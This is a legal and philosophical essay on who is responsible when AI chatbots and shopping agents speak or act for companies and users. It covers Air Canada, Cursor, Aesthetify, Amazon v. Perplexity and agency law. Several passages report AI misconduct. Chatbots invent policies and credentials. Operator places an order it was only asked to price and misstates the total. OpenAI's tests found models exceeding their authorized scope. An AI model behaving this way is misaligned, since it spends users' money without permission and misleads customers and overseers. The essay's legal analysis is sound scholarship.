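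In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people who have lost a close relative. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for a refund within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada would not pay the refund.

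Air Canada argued to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

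Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave out misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (He seems to have added up the ticket prices wrongly, which cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

If he had instead treated the chatbot as an agent with authority to grant refunds, Air Canada would have owed the refund no matter how carefully it had tested the software. On the ground he chose, a company that took reasonable care might owe nothing for the same mistake. We can also learn little about AI from the decision, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. An employee may have typed the mistaken sentence into a script. In a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada,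 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

### Cursor's invented policy and two German rulings

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. A customer support email from "Sam" told them that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. As Fortune reported, there was no new policy, and Sam was an AI system. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. According to eWeek, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy".

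Truell was right about that, and Air Canada was right that it did not give refunds after travel. Neither bot changed its company's policy. But a company can be right about its policy and still have misled its customers. If someone had bought a second Cursor subscription because of Sam's email, Truell's post would not have refunded the purchase.

A German court has since ruled on a clearer case of a chatbot making something up. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, and neither has trained as a specialist. When asked, the company's chatbot said both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human decided what it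 answered, and that the texts it drew on contained no such claim.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with customers, not a third party. The court reasoned that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot because, after the complaint, the company easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court allowed an appeal.

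The court's order is against the two doctors' company, Aesthetify, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes it as a ruling against the doctors themselves. The doctors are involved because a company cannot go to prison. If Aesthetify disobeyed the order and the court imposed detention, they would have to serve it as managing directors.

DLA Piper also suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable even when they weren't careless. That fits the Hamm ruling better than Moffatt's case, where Moffatt had to prove carelessness.

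Later that month LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. One summary had associated a publisher with fraud, drawing on a web page about a different business. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed, because the summary used its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It added that if these were not Google's statements, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made them. That is a good reason to want a defendant, but it does not show who made the statements. The court's better reason is that Google chose to offer the summaries and only Google can influence the algorithms behind them. (Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International.)

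### How a group comes to say anything

These rulings take for granted that a company can make a statement. Philosophers disagree about what that involves.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organized group is an agent in its own right. They define an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Their first example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A company can fit this definition too, though it must act through the people it authorizes.

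They also think that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, illustrates this with a chess club that is deciding whether to meet at the library on Friday nights. The members agree to do so if the library is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate, and they vote on each condition separately. A third of them think the library is not central, another third think the time is inconvenient, and the rest think the facilities are inadequate. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the club officially accepts that the library meets all three, although no member believes that it does.

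List and Pettit conclude that the club has a view of its own. Ludwig thinks we can describe the case without treating the club as another agent. The club's announcement that the library is suitable is sincere as long as its members are jointly committed to acting accordingly, for instance by turning up there on Fridays. On his account, "the club believes" is shorthand for that commitment.

On his account, a spokesperson's words count as the club's because the members and the audience have both accepted the arrangement. The members appoint her and give her a message. Even those who voted for another candidate help authorize her, because they accept the result of the vote. The audience must understand what spokespersons are for and know that she is one. She does not have to believe what she says. If a president's spokesman knowingly passes on a falsehood for him, we accuse the president of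 lying.

Some positions fall in between. According to Altner and Rachar's *Introduction*, Herlinde Pauer-Studer holds that a corporation's decision procedures and practices allow us to treat it as a responsible agent without supposing that it has mental states.

For Moffatt's purposes, it hardly matters whether List and Pettit or Ludwig is right. List and Pettit could say that the chatbot misreported the airline's view, and Ludwig could say that it misdescribed a practice the airline's staff were committed to. Both need to explain how the chatbot came to speak for the airline.

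### Chains of authorization

Air Canada's shareholders did not choose the chatbot, but on Ludwig's view they did not need to, because a group's proxies can have the power to appoint others. The shareholders might elect a board that appoints executives, who then put a manager in charge of the website, and that manager installs the chatbot. The chain can also include outsiders. Aesthetify told the court that a consulting firm had developed, configured and trained its chatbot.

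Nobody can pass on a power they lack, so a web manager who cannot change the refund rules cannot authorize a chatbot to change them. She can only set it up to tell customers what the rules are. This explains why the chatbot spoke for Air Canada about fares but could not create a new right to a refund. Ludwig also mentions spokespersons who have authority to make policy as well as announce it. If Cursor had given Sam that authority, the email would have established the login policy.

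Suppose a baggage handler joins Air Canada a year after the manager installed the chatbot. Ludwig wants to say that when a group acts, all its members contribute in some way, but she had no part in setting up the chain. He answers that by joining she accepts the organization's structure and the powers that go with each role, even if she does not know the details, just as people accept contracts without reading the fine print. Her acceptance makes her one of those who authorize the roles.

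This seems strained for a large company. The baggage handler took the job for the wages, and would have taken it even if the airline had no website. Ludwig's second answer seems stronger. Even if some members contribute nothing, a network of roles that individuals created and maintain is enough to explain the group's act. This gives up the claim that every member takes part, but it still doesn't require a group agent. List and Pettit have less trouble here, because a group agent can survive a change of members, and the newcomer doesn't have to authorize what the company has already set up.

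### A spokesperson who improvises

In the simplest case Ludwig describes, a spokesperson reads out a prepared statement. Most spokespeople have more freedom in their wording, and then only the gist of what they say counts as the principal's statement. In 2015 Marie Harf of the US State Department answered a question about defeating the Islamic State by saying, "I think there's a few stages here." Through her, the Obama administration was claiming that it had a plan in several stages, not that Harf thought it did.

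A principal can disavow anything a spokesperson says beyond her authority, as well as details it never specifically intended. It can also endorse these statements afterwards. People will often take its silence as endorsement if it knows what she said and has had a chance to object, so Truell had good reason to post quickly.

The 90-day window in Moffatt's case contradicted the rule that the chatbot was there to explain, so it was more than a detail, and on Ludwig's account Air Canada could disavow it. But the tribunal held that Air Canada itself had made the misleading representation. We can reconcile the two by separating what a company commits itself to from what it leads people to believe. By putting the chatbot on its website, Air Canada led Moffatt to believe that it gave late refunds, though it never committed itself to giving them.

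A human spokesperson can also speak for herself. In 2017 Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a spokesperson for President Trump, responded to a denial by Barack Obama by saying "I'm just not buying that", but told the interviewer that she could not speak for the president on whether he believed the denial. Ludwig points out that this lets a principal benefit from a remark and disown it later. The principal can do so only because Sanders can take responsibility for the remark as her own.

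A chatbot probably cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it, and that machines cannot be responsible for anything. They compare a machine's output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" at red things. The output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it. If they are right, a company that says "that was only the chatbot talking" is saying that nobody made the statement, even though the company invited customers to ask the chatbot questions.

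Sparrow and Flenady also worry that we may unjustly hold people responsible for claims they could not check. This worry is serious for a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system she cannot inspect, but less so for Air Canada, which could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own web page.

### Apparent authority

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a human agent who signs contracts in a company's name binds the company. But an agent can exceed its authority, so if a chatbot is an agent, the company can reply that the chatbot never had permission to promise a refund. Rivers's comparison with a web page rules out that reply, because it makes little sense to say that a web page has exceeded its authority.

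The law of agency addresses this question through apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, someone has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that person can act for the principal and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Suppose a furniture shop puts a clerk on the sales floor and privately forbids her to give discounts above 10%, but she gives a customer 15%. The shop has to honour the discount because it presented her as someone who could make sales and the customer had no way of knowing about the limit. If a stranger wearing a homemade badge offers the same discount, the shop owes the customer nothing, however convincing he is.

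Neither condition depends on what the clerk was thinking. The customer gets the discount whether the clerk forgot the limit or deliberately ignored it. Likewise, a company's liability would depend on its having put the chatbot on its help page under its own name and set it to answer questions about refunds, so showing that the chatbot has no beliefs or intentions would be no defence. Courts developed the doctrine for people, and it is not settled whether they will extend it to software. But the reason for it applies equally well to chatbots, because the customer can see only what the company shows her, while the company can change what its chatbot is allowed to say.

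The customer's belief must still be reasonable. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer-service bot that had no authority to give discounts but produced a coupon code for 80% off. When the ordering system rejected the code, the customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. An 80% discount should make anyone suspicious, and the rejected code was a further warning. A 90-day refund deadline is a much more ordinary offer for an airline to make.

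Air Canada could say that Moffatt also had a warning, since the chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule. The tribunal answered that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The court in Hamm went further and said that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. That trust may fade as people learn that chatbots make things up. Relying on a chatbot would then be less reasonable, and companies with unreliable chatbots would benefit from the chatbots' bad reputation. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google and held that a company is still liable for a false statement even if readers could have checked it.

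Ludwig requires the audience to recognize the spokesperson. Moffatt could tell that the chatbot belonged to the airline, and neither side claimed that it was an employee. Cursor's users knew that Sam was answering for customer support, but many did not know that Sam was a program. This probably still meets Ludwig's requirement, since the audience only has to know that the speaker has the principal's authority. The human name even strengthens the case for apparent authority, because people expect a member of staff to have looked up the policy before explaining it.

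### A bot as part of the group

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares companies with AI systems. Both can pursue goals and affect people's lives without being human, and when they do harm it can be hard to find an individual to blame. List tentatively argues that some AI systems could, like companies, be responsible for what they do. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had designed them to act as moral agents or someone else had accepted liability.

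This would not have helped Air Canada, though it may sound like the airline's "remarkable submission". Getting a refund rule wrong does not make a chatbot a moral agent, and nobody had agreed to pay for its mistakes in the airline's place. The comparison is also weaker on compensation, because a chatbot, like the glove-buying agent, has no money.

If a group is an agent that thinks through its parts, one of those parts might be a bot. Suppose the chess club stops voting on whether the library's facilities are adequate and lets a program decide from photographs and reviews. On List and Pettit's view, the program is now part of how the club forms its opinion. Ludwig could say that the members have agreed to treat the program's answer as settling the question, as they might agree to toss a coin, which wouldn't make the coin a member of the club.

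Either description works for a single decision. List and Pettit's description becomes more attractive if the program makes such decisions every week, on grounds that no member has looked at. Unlike a coin toss, the program would then supply reasons, and the club would regularly act for reasons that none of its members has.

A bot that only speaks for an organization can misstate the organization's policy, because the policy exists independently of what the bot says. A bot that helps make the policy can choose a bad one, but it can't misreport it in the same way. We can tell which kind a bot is by whether the rest of the organization acts on its output. Nobody at Cursor acted on the login policy that its bot Sam stated, so Sam was only a spokesperson, and it misstated the company's policy.

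Aesthetify's chatbot could both book appointments and answer questions. If it booked a patient for ten o'clock on Tuesday, the clinic would keep the time free and a doctor would expect her. But telling people that Dr. Rick was a specialist did not change his qualifications.

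## A shopping assistant logs in to Amazon: tool, messenger or representative

Unlike Aesthetify's chatbot, which answered questions on its own company's website, a shopping assistant goes to someone else's website, where the owner may not want it. When one such assistant shopped on Amazon, American judges had to decide who had entered Amazon's computers.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant can also log in to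 the user's account and place orders.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want the company's AI products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's complaint, which alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier. Amazon sued that November. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's response that Amazon was trying to protect its advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

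### The customer's permission and Amazon's

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's site while the case continued. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorization, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

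Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she based this on the 2016 case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, but Facebook told it to stay out. The judges imagined a woman who lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box. If he turns up at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him, her permission does not entitle him to come back.

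A customer can likewise give an AI agent the power to buy a television for her, but not the power to decide who may enter Amazon's store, because she doesn't have that power herself.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order within about a week and set it aside on 4 August. The court concluded that it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers, and it did not decide whether the customer's permission was enough.

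Following an earlier Supreme Court case, the court took accessing a computer to mean entering it. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, because they communicated only with the customer's computer. The Assistant could not be the one who had entered either, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers were telling the Assistant where to go, but the court replied that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entering. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to be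 sent on Facebook without passing through a user's computer.

The court also relied on the rule that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

The court's conclusion seems reasonable for the question it asked. When a driving instructor tells a pupil where to turn at each corner, the pupil still drives the car into the car park. But the pupil is watching the road, whereas a Comet user may be doing something else while the Assistant shops, so she may have entered Amazon's site without choosing anything there.

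### What the court left open

The decision covers only "access" under the federal Act and a similar California law, and it concerns only Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss that the Act requires. An AI company that controlled its agent more closely, or whose servers contacted Amazon's directly, might still count as accessing the site. Perplexity may also be liable on other grounds, such as tort.

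In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, suggests that Amazon might have claims against Perplexity's users if they are the ones who access Amazon. He compares the case to *Cablevision*, in which a court held that customers who recorded television programmes on a company's equipment made the copies themselves, because they pressed the button.

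Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before that filing, it had begun to block Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

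At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). If employees ran the Assistant on Amazon themselves, they would be the users under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the Assistant connects to Amazon differently on those devices, the court may have to decide what the Ninth Circuit left open.

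None of these rulings settles who decides what to buy when an AI agent shops for someone. Lawyers have an older distinction for that.

### Carrying a decision and making one

A messenger delivers a decision that someone else has already made. A representative makes a decision himself, and it binds the person he represents.

Roman lawyers called a messenger a *nuntius*. Gaius, a second-century jurist, wrote that people in different places could agree on a sale by letter or through a messenger, whereas a formal spoken promise required both parties to be present. The messenger thus served the same purpose as a letter. Roman law had no general rule that let one free person make a contract binding only another. A ship's captain, the case from which Hobbes's theory descends, could bind the ship's owner, but he was bound too.

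The German Civil Code, in force since 1900, has separate rules for messengers and representatives. Under section 164, if a representative declares something in the principal's name and within his authority, the declaration takes effect directly for and against the principal. Suppose Helga wants a television and sends her nephew to a dealer. He is her messenger if she has picked the set and he only says "My aunt will take that one", but he is her representative if she has left the choice to him.

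The nephew needs some legal capacity to be a representative, because he makes a declaration of his own. A child under seven cannot make a legally valid one. Section 165 allows older minors to represent people, since the aunt who chose to send a child bears the consequences of a bad bargain. A messenger needs no legal capacity, and German law students learn a rhyme saying that no child is too small to be one.

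The nephew's knowledge may also matter. Suppose he knows that the television has a faulty speaker. A buyer who knows about a defect at the time of purchase generally can't complain about it later. If he chose the set for Helga, his knowledge is decisive under section 166 and she loses her complaint, but it is irrelevant if she chose the set herself and he only delivered her acceptance. The same rule applies to mistakes, so if a representative misreads the price tag, his error is the one that can undo the contract. Helga can't abuse this rule by sending someone ignorant to buy a set she knows is faulty, because she can't plead a representative's ignorance when he is following her specific instructions.

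Suppose Helga offers €299 but her messenger tells the dealer €399. Under section 120, she can withdraw from the contract because of the mistake, but she has to do so promptly. Under section 122, she then normally has to pay what the dealer lost by relying on the contract, such as the cost of a wasted delivery. If she does nothing, she owes €399. If a representative whom she had limited to €299 agrees to pay €399, she is generally not bound unless she adopts the deal, and the dealer has to pursue the representative.

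Helga is worse off with a messenger, even though he has less power than a representative, because she chose how to send her message and the dealer had no way of knowing that it had changed on the way. Most German lawyers make an exception when a messenger deliberately falsifies the message, and treat him like a representative without authority.

### Whose will a representative expresses

In the nineteenth century, German jurists disagreed about how much a representative differs from a messenger. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, in the second volume of *Das Obligationenrecht* (1853), thought that a representative carries the principal's will just as a messenger does, even if she has left him some choice. This makes it easy to explain why Helga is bound, because the contract expresses her own will.

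But Helga may never have heard of the television her nephew chose. Savigny could rightly answer that she wanted whichever one he picked. But that does not help when the nephew misreads the price tag, because Helga made no mistake about a price she never saw. To know whether the decision rested on an error, we have to look at the nephew, who made the decision.

Rudolf von Jhering, Bernhard Windscheid and others defended the rival "representation theory", on which the representative forms his own will and the law assigns its consequences to the principal. The drafters of the Civil Code largely followed them, which is why the representative's knowledge and mistakes are what matter under section 166. But their theory gives the authorization a smaller role, since Helga's will is no longer part of the contract. In 1885 Ludwig Mitteis proposed a compromise, on which principal and representative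 make the contract together, each contributing the part that he or she decided. Garcia-Godinez's modern view that a proxy action consists of an authorization and an execution is similar, and it fits the rule about specific instructions well.

In an 1866 article, Paul Laband distinguished a representative's mandate from his authority, which earlier lawyers had tended to treat as one thing. The mandate is the agreement between the principal and the representative about what he is to do for her. His authority is his power to change her legal position with outsiders. Laband pointed out that either can exist without the other.

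His best evidence was the *Prokura*, a broad commercial authority that a German merchant can give to a senior employee. Suppose a furniture maker gives his manager this authority but forbids her to spend more than €10,000 at a time. She orders timber for €15,000. The firm has to pay the timber merchant, because private limits on a *Prokura* do not affect outsiders, but she has broken her agreement with the firm. (The merchant can't take advantage of this if he conspired with her, or if the abuse was obvious.)

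An ordinary power of attorney is less independent, and normally ends when the underlying job does. But Laband's separation is useful for thinking about AI agents. An instruction such as "Spend no more than €300" works like a mandate. The seller doesn't see that limit, only an order from a logged-in account with a valid card. A customer who hands over that account gives the agent the practical means to buy far more than she asked for.

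### Two instructions for buying a television

Suppose Sara sends her AI agent a link and writes, "Buy this television at 299." She has chosen the set, the seller and the price. The agent may still decide which button to click first, but Sara had already decided to make the contract, so the agent is in a messenger's position.

On another day she writes, "Find me a good television." Taken literally, this is only a request for a search, so the agent would exceed its authority by buying anything. Suppose she adds "and order it", and the agent compares 40 sets and orders one for €340 because reviewers praise the picture. Sara decided to get a television, but the agent decided which one.

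The instruction "Order the cheapest 43-inch set in stock" falls between these two. Sara doesn't know which set that is, but her instruction determines it. Two shoppers who followed it correctly would choose the same television. If she had asked for a good one, they could choose different televisions without either making a mistake.

So the agent is no longer just transmitting Sara's decision once it has to settle something that matters to the contract and that her instruction, sensibly read, leaves open. If the seller in her link has run out and the agent buys the same set from another seller at €299, it has already chosen whom she deals with. She may not care, but she might if the second seller is slow to give refunds.

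The agent can also return the decision to Sara by showing her two sets. If she taps one, the agent carries her choice to the shop, even if she barely read the descriptions. But she has chosen only between those two sets, and the agent's developer may have influenced which two she saw.

A consumer in the European Union can usually return an online purchase within 14 days, so the legal difference may not matter much to Sara. It matters more to a business such as a hotel. Suppose the hotel tells its agent to order four sets of a particular model at €299, and the agent orders 40. If the agent is a messenger, the hotel can withdraw from the order but has to cover the dealer's wasted costs. If it is a representative that exceeded its authority, the hotel may owe nothing, leaving the dealer with a claim against the software agent itself.

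A German online shop meant to sell a laptop for €2,650, but an error in transferring the price to its website changed it to €245. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let the shop withdraw from a sale at the lower price, treating the error much like a slip in a message. This reasoning works because someone had decided on €2,650. If a program had set the price at €245 itself, there would have been no other intended price for it to transmit incorrectly.

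### Where AI agents fit

The simplest answer is that an AI agent is an instrument of the person who uses it. A comment in the American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement* takes this position. It holds that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense because programs are "at present" instrumentalities of their users, even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. The German Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2012 about an airline's automatic booking system. It held that the person who uses the computer makes the declaration, and that its meaning depends on how a human recipient would understand it. An advantage of this answer is that Sara cannot escape a contract by blaming her software.

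But calling something a tool does not settle whose tool it is. The Ninth Circuit said that the Assistant depends on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers, in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*. The court treated it as the user's tool because her browser made the connection. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own machines, the court might decide differently, even though the user would type the same request and receive the same television. A defender of the instrument view could answer that the connection matters for hacking but not for contracts, because the order comes from Sara's account and she set the agent to work. That is a good answer, but it makes the result depend on what Sara authorized, as it would with a human representative.

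If the agent is a messenger, Sara's position is clearer, because section 120 covers messages that go wrong through a "facility" as well as through a person. But a messenger needs a message, and "find me a good television and order it" doesn't specify a particular set. One reply compares the user to someone who signs a blank order form and lets another person fill it in. The signer is generally bound by what the other person writes, at least towards a seller who couldn't tell that someone else had filled in the form. This explains well why Sara has to pay, but it doesn't make the agent a messenger, because the person who fills in the form chooses what to order.

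This suggests applying the rules on representatives by analogy. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, argued in 2018 for giving software agents enough legal capacity to represent people, without making them persons in every respect. Section 165 supports his proposal because it already accepts representatives who could not bind themselves. (Irene's house sale raised the question of whether software can have the intention that a proxy may need.) German courts have also applied these rules by analogy to a shared login. A man had put bar furnishings up for auction through his partner's eBay account without telling her. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice treated him like someone acting as her representative, and held that she was not bound because she had neither authorized him nor led buyers to think that she had. An AI agent that uses its owner's login likewise appears to the seller to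 be the account's owner.

When the agent oversteps its limits, the German rules, like Hobbes's, leave the dealer to seek compensation from the representative. The man with the eBay login could have paid, but a software agent has no money. A legislature could make the user or the provider pay instead, but that would be a new rule, not an analogy to the existing ones. It would also have to decide which information available to the software counts as the user's knowledge. If the agent has processed a page that mentions a faulty speaker, Sara should probably count as knowing about the fault, since she sent the agent to read the page for her. It is much less obvious that she should count as knowing everything in the data its developer trained it on.

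Some people would therefore give AI agents a category of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". UNCITRAL's more modest model law leaves open what automated systems are and, by default, attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose.

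"Messenger" and "representative" describe what someone does on a particular occasion, and a new status would have to account for that. Helga's nephew can be her messenger in the morning and her representative in the afternoon, and Sara's agent can switch roles within one conversation. If a legislature put all AI agents in one class, judges would still have to decide who bears the loss when Sara's agent orders the wrong model, and the answer should depend on whether she had chosen a model. UNCITRAL's approach avoids most of this difficulty because it starts from how the system is used.

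It is more plausible to classify each purchase than the program as a whole. When Sara sends a link and a price, the messenger's rules fit. When she leaves the choice open, the representative's rules fit better, with somebody other than the software responsible for the choice. In practice, the difference is hard to prove because both instructions can end in the same click. To find out which one Sara gave, a seller would need the record of her conversation with the agent, which only she and the company that runs the agent are likely to have.

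## An AI agent buys eggs nobody told it to buy: adopting an unauthorized act afterwards

Sara's seller could not see what she had asked her agent to do. In a case from early 2025, the user's instruction is on record, and he did not ask the agent to buy anything. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described trying out Operator, OpenAI's AI agent, which worked in its own web browser. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered".

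Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services, and he supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved there. On one site it found eggs for $5.99, but the minimum order was $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert on his phone about a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees for priority, delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43.

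Fowler let Operator fill a basket only to see a price. This weakens the argument that it had implied authority to buy, even though he had also mentioned delivery and logged in for it. OpenAI's own rule, published in *Introducing Operator*, was that the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order, and the company admitted to Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical authorization from legal authority. By that distinction, Operator was able to pay with Fowler's saved card without having the authority to do so.

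Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorized to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, however, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could continue without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this was unsafe.

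GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. This is plausible, since an agent that treats a missing approval as another obstacle will place the order. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

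### Keeping the eggs

Suppose Fowler shrugs, pays the bill and makes an omelette. Lawyers call this ratification, which is a principal's later adoption of an act that someone did for him without authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, he can ratify by saying that he accepts the purchase or by behaving in a way that reasonably suggests he does. The purchase then has the same effect as if he had authorized it beforehand. (Instacart might not need his approval if it could rely on apparent authority.)

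One condition of ratification is that Operator bought the eggs for Fowler, or at least professed to. If it had bought them for a neighbour and the courier had delivered them to Fowler by mistake, Fowler could not make the purchase his own by approving of it.

He must also have been able to authorize the purchase. In the English case *Kelner v. Baxter* (1866), the promoters of a hotel company bought wine for it before it existed. The court held that the company could not adopt the purchase later, so the promoters had to pay.

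To ratify the purchase, Fowler has to know the material facts, meaning those that would matter to someone deciding whether to take the deal. Operator told him the total was $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If he had eaten the eggs believing this, he would not have ratified the purchase at its actual total of $31.43.

He must also adopt the whole purchase or none of it. He can't keep the eggs and refuse the $3 priority fee, even though he was in no hurry.

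Finally, he must approve the act in time. In *Bird v. Brown* (1850), a man acting for an unpaid seller, but without the seller's authority, stopped goods on their way to an insolvent buyer. The seller had the right to stop the goods only while they were in transit. By the time he approved, the voyage was over and the people handling the buyer's insolvency had claimed the goods, so the approval came too late.

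### Adopting a contract after the other side has withdrawn

*Bolton Partners v. Lambert* (1889) is the best-known case on when an adoption takes effect. Lambert offered to take over a company's sugar works, and in December 1886 one of its directors accepted for the company without authority. Lambert withdrew his offer in January, and the board adopted the director's acceptance later that month. The Court of Appeal held that the adoption took effect from December, so the contract already bound Lambert when he tried to withdraw.

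The decision can be defended on the ground that Lambert had offered to make this very contract and thought he had made it. But the company could still refuse to be bound, while Lambert had no way to withdraw. Suppose a café's AI agent orders coffee for £4,000 without authority, for delivery in a month. If the price of the coffee rises to £4,600, the owner can adopt the order, and if it falls to £3,500, she can disown it. Under *Bolton*, the seller cannot escape by cancelling before she adopts it. She keeps this advantage until she decides, though English courts require her to decide within a reasonable time.

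The *Restatement* has the opposite rule. An adoption comes too late once the other side has shown that it wants to withdraw, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding the other side to the deal would be unfair. Under this rule, Lambert would not have been bound.

The American rule seems fairer, particularly when the agent is software. A defender of *Bolton* can say, much as Hobbes would, that if the principal disowns the deal, the other side can still sue the agent for claiming authority he didn't have. But the coffee seller can get nothing from the café's AI agent, so he should at least be free to look for another customer.

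### The buyer who kept his purpose to himself

In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant* (1901), a corn merchant named Roberts had authority to buy wheat jointly for himself and the Keighley firm, up to a certain price. He agreed to pay Durant more than that. He meant the wheat to be for both of them, but he bought it in his own name and did not mention the firm. The next day, the firm agreed to take the wheat with him at the higher price. When neither of them took delivery, Durant resold it at a loss and sued the firm.

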